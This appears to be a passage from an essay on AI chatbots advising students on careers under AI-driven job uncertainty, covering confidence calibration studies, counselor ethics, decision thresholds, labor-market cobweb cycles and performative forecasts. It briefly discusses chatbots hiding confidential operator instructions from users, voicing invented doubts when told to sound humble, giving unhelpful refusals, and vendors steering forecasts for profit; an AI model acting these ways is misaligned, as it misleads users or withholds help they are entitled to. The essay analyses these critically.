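Universities and careers services that build on these models have their own interests. A university might instruct its chatbot not to discuss job losses in the subjects it teaches. OpenAI's 2025 Spec addressed hidden instructions like this with a harmless example, in which a company tells the model to use only metric units and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometers. Giving kilometers without comment counts as misleading the user. By the same logic, the university's chatbot should admit that it can't discuss job prospects. But the Spec made an exception for instructions explicitly marked as confidential, and a university might mark this one confidential.

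### How people read a chatbot's confidence

Even a well-worded chatbot answer can mislead people if they misread it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people in the US. Each person read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to each answer, which users normally can't see.

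| Model and type of question | Model's confidence (AUROC) | People's estimates (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, scoring close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though the models held useful information about which answers were right. On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were right more often than they were. The choice of questions may have made this overestimate worse. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the two models got only 50% to 55% right, and people used to better results would have expected more. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so bad at spotting the wrong answers.

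In a second experiment, the researchers had the models open their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation. People's trust closely matched how sure the answer sounded. They also trusted longer explanations more, but these didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none. A student who reads two pages on the future of accounting may therefore trust the forecast more than one who reads two lines, without being any better at judging whether it is right.

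Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to agree. Nobody used a system that worked this way. In the ratings they kept, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. People's own answers did not become more accurate, though, because most of them didn't know the subjects and had no better answer to give. The student is in much the same position, since they can learn from a well-worded warning that a forecast is shaky and still have no better forecast to use.

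Hedged wording should also reflect real uncertainty. One question in the study was about two carts that collide and stick together, and the model correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it suggested that the carts might move in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A developer who simply tells a chatbot to sound humble about careers could get similar invented doubts.

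The models in these experiments are old, and the questions had known answers, but stated confidence is still unreliable in newer work. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. If this holds for careers, a chatbot would be too hesitant about whether AI can match invoices to payments and too sure about what will happen to audit jobs in 2032. The student would then have the most reason to discount its confidence on questions like the one about audit jobs, which matter most to them.

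Developers also adjust how much doubt their chatbots express. OpenAI said its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing" because they interrupt the flow of conversation. Cutting empty caveats makes the useful ones easier to see. But the student needs a caveat such as "this figure is from 2024", even though it also interrupts the flow.

### What career counselors owe their clients

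Career counselors have faced versions of these problems for decades. The professional codes of Britain's Career Development Institute and the US National Career Development Association require members to work within their competence and put the client's interests first. The British code also stresses impartiality, and the American one warns against relying on out-of-date assessment results. A chatbot held to the same duties would have to admit that it can't forecast 2045, respect the student's right to choose accounting anyway, and stop presenting exposure scores from 2023 as current.

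Counselors have conflicts of interest as well. Schools in England receive funding for pupils who stay on after 16, which gives them a reason to recommend staying. The law requires schools to arrange independent and impartial careers guidance. No similar rule seems to require chatbot developers to offer students a second opinion from someone who doesn't sell AI.

A career counselor can ask why a student picked accounting, notice that the student looks miserable describing it, and see them again in the spring. A client can also complain to the professional body, which can discipline the counselor. But few counselors know much about AI progress, and unlike doctors and lawyers, they often don't need a license. A chatbot is right to recommend a careers adviser for questions about the student, but an adviser asked to forecast what AI will do to auditing may just ask a chatbot.

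### Four answers to the student

Suppose the student asks, "I'm in my first year of accounting. Will AI take the jobs before I graduate?" Here are four invented answers.

- Refusal: "I can't predict the job market. You may want to speak to a careers adviser."
- Confident verdict: "Yes. AI will do nearly all accounting by 2030, so switch to nursing now."
- Vague hedge: "AI may change parts of accounting, but human skills will remain important. Stay adaptable and you'll be well placed."
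- Dated estimate: "As of December 2026, I'd say there's about a 60% chance that British firms will hire fewer trainee accountants in 2030 than in 2025. AI already handles some bookkeeping, and young Americans in exposed jobs have lost ground since 2022, though AI may not be the main cause. A qualified person still has to sign company audits. I found no good test of AI on whole audits, and chatbots have no record on four-year forecasts, so 45% or 75% would also be reasonable. New hiring figures from the big firms could change my estimate."

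The table gives each answer up to two marks for each of the four demands.

| Answer | Supported by evidence | Fitting probability | Volunteers what matters | No false impression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Confident verdict | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vague hedge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dated estimate | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The refusal loses a mark because it wrongly suggests that nobody knows anything about the question. The verdict gets its one mark for raising a risk the student should know about. It might turn out to be right, but no evidence available in December 2026 justifies its certainty, and it compares accounting with nursing without examining nursing.

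The hedge sounds more reasonable than the verdict but is no better. Its first sentence fits almost any outcome, including one in which firms stop hiring graduates altogether, so nobody could show it was wrong. The student will probably remember only "you'll be well placed", an unsupported prediction. The refusal is more honest because it at least doesn't look like an answer.

The dated estimate also has flaws. Nobody can confirm the 60% before 2030, and it describes firms' hiring, not this student's chance of getting a job, which could stay good even if openings fell by a tenth. The student may also trust the estimate too much because it is long and detailed. A better version would begin with "I'm not very sure, but about 60%", in case the student stops reading there.

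## Choosing a career step when the forecast is uncertain

The student can often choose well with a poor forecast by first working out how high the risk of a fall in hiring would have to be to change the decision. A 60% chance that accounting firms will hire fewer trainees in 2030 isn't enough to settle the choice, because even a large fall matters only if another degree would turn out better.

### Finding the threshold

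Suppose the student can stay in accounting or move to a broader business degree. The figures below are invented ratings of how good each result would be for this student, counting pay, debt and enjoyment.

| | Most entry-level accounting work stays with people | Most of it goes to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting degree | 100 | 30 |
| Broader degree | 75 | 60 |

If p is the probability that most of the work goes to AI, the expected values are

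accounting: 100(1 − p) + 30p = 100 − 70p

broader degree: 75(1 − p) + 60p = 75 − 15p.

Accounting and the broader degree are equal on average when 25 = 55p, so p is about 45%. Accounting is better on average if p is lower than that, and the broader degree is better if p is higher.

Accounting is 25 points better in the good case and 30 points worse in the bad one, so the threshold is 25/(25 + 30), or about 45%. Only the ratio of the two numbers matters, so the student only needs to judge how much worse one mistake would be than the other. The threshold is 50% if the mistakes would be equally bad, and 33% if wrongly choosing accounting would be twice as bad as wrongly rejecting it.

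A forecast of 10% to 30% is enough to favor accounting, which is better across the whole range. A forecast of 20% to 60% is too wide to decide between them, because accounting leads by 86 to 72 at 20%, but the broader degree leads by 66 to 58 at 60%.

The same figures show how much a better forecast could help. At p = 40%, the student's best choice is accounting, worth 72. Someone who knew the outcome in advance would average 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84, so even a perfect forecast would add only 12 points. At p = 10%, it would add 3.

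Many predictions about AI don't affect this choice. If AI hurts office work in general, for example, the broader degree might also be worth only 30 in the bad case, and then accounting is never the worse choice, however likely the bad case is. Facts about the present can matter more than forecasts. If accounting graduates who miss out on a traineeship usually find decent work elsewhere, accounting might be worth 45 in the bad case instead of 30. The threshold would then be 25/40, or about 63%, and accounting would be the better choice across the whole forecast range of 20% to 60%. The student can ask the university what those graduates are doing now, which is much easier than forecasting AI.

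### Expected value or smallest regret

If the student doesn't trust the probability at all, they can use minimax regret, a rule from decision theory that needs no probabilities. Regret is the gap between the result the student gets and the best one they could have had. The student's largest possible regret is 30 points with accounting and 25 with the broader degree, so under this rule they would choose the broader degree because its maximum is smaller.

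Minimax regret ignores probabilities, which is a drawback when the student knows something about them. If the chance of the bad outcome were only 5%, accounting would be worth 96.5 on average and the broader degree about 74, but minimax regret would still favor the broader degree. Adding an option can also change which of the existing options the rule favors. If the student could also choose a finance degree worth 130 in the good case and 10 in the bad one, the largest regret would be 30 for accounting, 55 for the broader degree and 50 for finance. The rule would then favor accounting over the broader degree, even though the student wouldn't take the finance degree.

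Comparing expected values lets a student use weak evidence. Near the threshold, a small error in the forecast can change the choice, but the wrong choice is only slightly worse. At a probability of 40%, for example, the expected values of the two degrees differ by only three points. But if a chatbot gives a forecast of 20% when the evidence supports 70%, the student could make a much worse choice.

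A compromise is to use the whole range and choose the option with the smaller maximum average loss. Between 20% and 60%, choosing accounting would lose the student at most 8 points on average (at 60%), while choosing the broader degree could lose them 14 (at 20%), so this method favors accounting. With two options, it amounts to comparing the middle of the range, here 40%, with the threshold. It still depends on the range reflecting the real uncertainty, and several chatbots can agree on a range that is too narrow.

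I expect most students to do best by maximizing expected value when they have some real evidence, and by minimizing regret when the chatbot gives a different number every time they ask.

### Keeping options open

Often the student doesn't have to decide everything now. Suppose they can stay in accounting for a year, look at the evidence again, and then decide whether to move to the broader degree. If they move, they would lose 5 points for the fees and lost time. The chance of the bad outcome is 40%, and whichever outcome is coming, the year's news has a 75% chance of indicating it correctly.

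Bad news raises the probability to 67%. Accounting is then worth 53 points and switching is worth 65 − 5 = 60, so the student switches. Good news lowers the probability to 18%, and the student stays. Averaged over both kinds of news, this plan is worth 75 points, compared with 72 for committing to accounting now. The three-point gain is modest and disappears if the penalty for switching exceeds about 12 points, since the student would then stay whatever the news.

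Universities can help students by making it easier to switch degrees, which requires no forecast. vandenBerg (2026) argues for this in *Let 17-year-olds change their minds*, saying that colleges make teenagers bet their futures on a guess. Students deciding between two degrees can also choose courses that count toward both.

Trying the work early is another low-risk step. A few weeks of keeping the books for a local charity, or a summer job at a small firm, would show the student whether they like the work and how much of it AI already does there. A chatbot can't tell them whether they'll like it, and usually has no data on how much of the work nearby firms give to AI.

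It helps to set review dates in advance, such as before choosing second-year courses, applying for internships and starting the final year. For each date, the student writes down what would change their mind, perhaps a fall of a third in local firms' graduate hiring. Otherwise they may react to every alarming headline, or ignore them all because they have already paid for two years.

The threshold also rises with time, because the student loses more by switching later. If leaving accounting after a year would lose them 5 points, they should leave only if the risk is above 30/55, or about 55%. By the final year, they might lose 20 points, and the threshold would be 82%. A student whose estimate has risen from 40% to 50% after a year should therefore stay, even though they wouldn't have chosen accounting if their estimate had been 50% at the start.

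Hedging has drawbacks too. A student who chooses the broader degree gives up 25 points if accounting turns out fine, and someone who keeps every option open may never get good at anything. Early commitment helps in some careers. Concert violinists can't start at 25, and a would-be radiologist who waits for AI's effects to become clear will qualify that much later. In accounting, a student who puts off specializing might miss the internships from which firms pick their trainees.

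Waiting for better evidence can't be worth more than a perfect forecast. If putting off the choice for a year loses the student 8 points, waiting could be worthwhile at a risk of 40%, where a perfect forecast is worth 12 points, but only if very good evidence arrives during the year. At a risk of 10%, even a perfect forecast wouldn't make up for the delay, so the student should commit.

### When millions get the same advice

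The discussion so far has considered a single student, whose choice doesn't affect the job market. But a popular chatbot advises many people at once, and this is already happening with university applications in China. About 12.9 million people registered for the 2026 entrance exam, the gaokao, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (Zhang, 2026) reports that about 78% of candidates have used AI to search for universities or draft an application plan. It also gives a forecast of over 92 million users of such tools. That is about seven times the number of candidates, so the forecast must include many parents or count people more than once.

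The *Beijing News* editorial *高考志愿填报莫过度迷信AI* (新京报, 2026) warns against blind trust in AI, pointing out that students with the same score get nearly the same suggestions. If enough of them follow the suggestions, the entry score for those courses rises, and a choice that looked safe becomes risky. Experts also warned about a surge in similar applications in CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026). Neither article measures the effect. AI may also spread applicants out by introducing them to unfamiliar universities. One father told He (2026), in *How AI is changing the way China’s students select a university degree*, that his family had previously known only about universities near home.

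It can take years to find out that a career is overcrowded, compared with weeks for a course. Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, studied this delay among American engineers from 1948 to 1972. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) explains the model. When demand jumps, as it did when the US founded NASA in 1958, training new engineers takes years, so pay rises and employers complain of a shortage. The high pay attracts students, who graduate together about four years later, and pay drops. People then talk of a glut, enrollment falls, and four years later engineers are scarce again. On a graph of supply and demand, these swings trace an inward spiral that looks like a cobweb, which gives the model its name.

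A false alarm about AI could start the same cycle. In this invented example, 50,000 accountants normally graduate each year and start at $60,000. Every extra thousand graduates lowers starting pay by $1,000, and every extra $1,000 of pay attracts 800 more students. In 2027, chatbots predict that AI will take the jobs, and only 30,000 students enroll. AI then has no effect on demand for accountants. The table shows every fourth class.

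| Class enrolls | Class graduates | Number of graduates | Starting pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2031 | 30,000 | $80,000 |
| 2031 | 2035 | 66,000 | $44,000 |
| 2035 | 2039 | 37,000 | $73,000 |

The students who ignored the warning do very well, and the ones who do badly enrolled in 2031, when high pay made accounting look like a safe choice.

Suppose the warning was right, and AI cut demand enough to lower starting pay by $20,000. With only 30,000 graduates, pay would stay at $60,000, and the forecast would look wrong because people had acted on it.

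The size of such swings depends on whether students look ahead. In Freeman's cobweb model, they mostly go by current pay. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that enrollment responds strongly to career prospects, and that a model in which students partly forecast future demand fits the data reasonably well. Students who expect a glut are less likely to enroll, which makes the glut smaller. The two kinds of model can be hard to tell apart by how well they fit the data. In a study of teachers, *Cobweb versus rational expectations models*, the cobweb model fitted almost as well as the forward-looking one, but their simulations gave strikingly different results.

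AI itself might weaken the cycle. Kuehn and Salzman explain that engineers' pay can rise sharply in a shortage partly because firms can't easily find a substitute for their skills. If AI can do much of a junior accountant's work, firms may respond to a shortage of juniors by buying more AI instead of raising pay. A student who stays in accounting hoping that others will leave may then not get the higher pay that a shortage would otherwise bring.

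So far, US students are leaving computer science but not accounting. At the University of Tennessee, the number of computer science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell by 17% in a year (MarketWatch, 2026). Across the US, enrollment in computer science and in programming each fell by more than 10% in 2025–26, while healthcare and engineering grew by about 3%, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis described in *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Accounting Undergrad Enrollment Continues to Trend Upward, Data Shows* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that accounting enrollment at four-year programs rose by 8.9% to 205,180 in spring 2026, its third yearly rise in a row. An American accounting student will therefore graduate into more competition, regardless of how AI develops.

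A chatbot that warns a student about AI's effect on accounting should also mention enrollment. *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* (2015), from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, attributes wage cycles to students who choose a field for its current pay and overlook its pay history. Ten years of data on pay and graduate numbers would show the student whether accounting has had such cycles.

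### Forecasts that can still come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a modern example. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to that road and make it busy.

Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, answered Morgenstern in 1954. A forecaster who knows how people will react can look for a number that stays right after publication. Let x be the share of accounting graduates who, according to chatbots, won't find accounting work, and let R(x) be the share who then don't. Suppose, with invented figures, that

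R(x) = 0.5 − 0.25x,

because a gloomier forecast means fewer students and less competition. If chatbots say 0%, the result is 50%. If they say 50%, it is 37.5%. But if they say 40%, it is 40%, and the forecast comes true.

Some such number always exists if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. Giving every student the same advice could break this condition. If every student used the 45% threshold from the example above, nobody would leave accounting at a forecast of 44%, and everyone who could would leave at 46%. If the result is 50% when they stay and 30% when they leave, no single forecast can come true. Real students have different debts, talents and tastes, so their thresholds differ and the reaction is smoother. This is another reason for a chatbot to help each student find their own threshold instead of giving everyone the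 same verdict.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can stay calibrated by randomizing between forecasts, even when a small change in the forecast causes a sudden change in how people react. In the example, the forecaster could say just under 45% with probability 0.75 and just over 45% with probability 0.25. The average result would be 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 30% = 45%.

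Perdomo also showed that such forecasts can be calibrated and still explain none of the variation in what happens. Accuracy is also not enough because a forecast can come true by causing the outcome. Suppose chatbots predict that firms will stop hiring juniors, strong students avoid the field, and firms then automate the work because they can't find good applicants. An optimistic forecast might also have come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this effect "steering", as opposed to "learning". A developer that sells accounting software could profit from steering, and its forecasts would score perfectly.

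No study seems to have measured whether chatbots' career advice has changed how many people enter an occupation, so for now these are models of what could happen.

### Keeping score of the adviser

The student can't wait until 2036 to find out whether the chatbot forecasts well, but can ask it for forecasts that resolve sooner and write them down. Each entry needs a date, a probability, the model's name and a source that will settle the question. It also helps if the student records their own guess. Here are three invented entries from December 2026.

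| Forecast | Settled by | Chatbot | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four largest British accounting firms hire fewer graduates in 2027 than in 2026 | the firms' announcements, early 2028 | 65% | 50% |
| An AI system scores above 40% on the Remote Labor Index by December 2027 | the published leaderboard | 70% | 30% |
| A British regulator lets an AI system sign a company audit by December 2028 | the regulator's website | 3% | 10% |

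Once the questions resolve, the student can compare Brier scores. The forecasts should cover several steps, from benchmark results to hiring and pay, because a chatbot may be good at forecasting benchmarks and poor at forecasting hiring. Benchmark forecasts are also useful because students' choices can't affect the results. A widely repeated warning about accounting pay, by contrast, may score badly because people heeded it and avoided the problem.

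Three forecasts, or even 20, won't show much. Take a chatbot that always says 70% and is right 70% of the time. Its average Brier score is 0.21, which beats the 0.25 for always saying 50%, but the difference on a single question varies a lot, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. To be fairly sure the 0.04 advantage isn't luck, the student would need about

(2 × 0.18 / 0.04)² ≈ 80 questions,

and more if the questions tend to go the same way, as questions about AI probably do.

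The student can learn even less from one bad result. If they choose accounting at a 20% risk, it will go wrong one time in five, even though the choice was right given what they knew. A single student can't grade a chatbot, but a university careers service could. Each autumn, it could ask several chatbots and a few human advisers the same 100 questions, each with a date by which the outcome will be known. It could compare their forecasts with a simple rule, such as always predicting "no change", and publish the scores as the outcomes become known.
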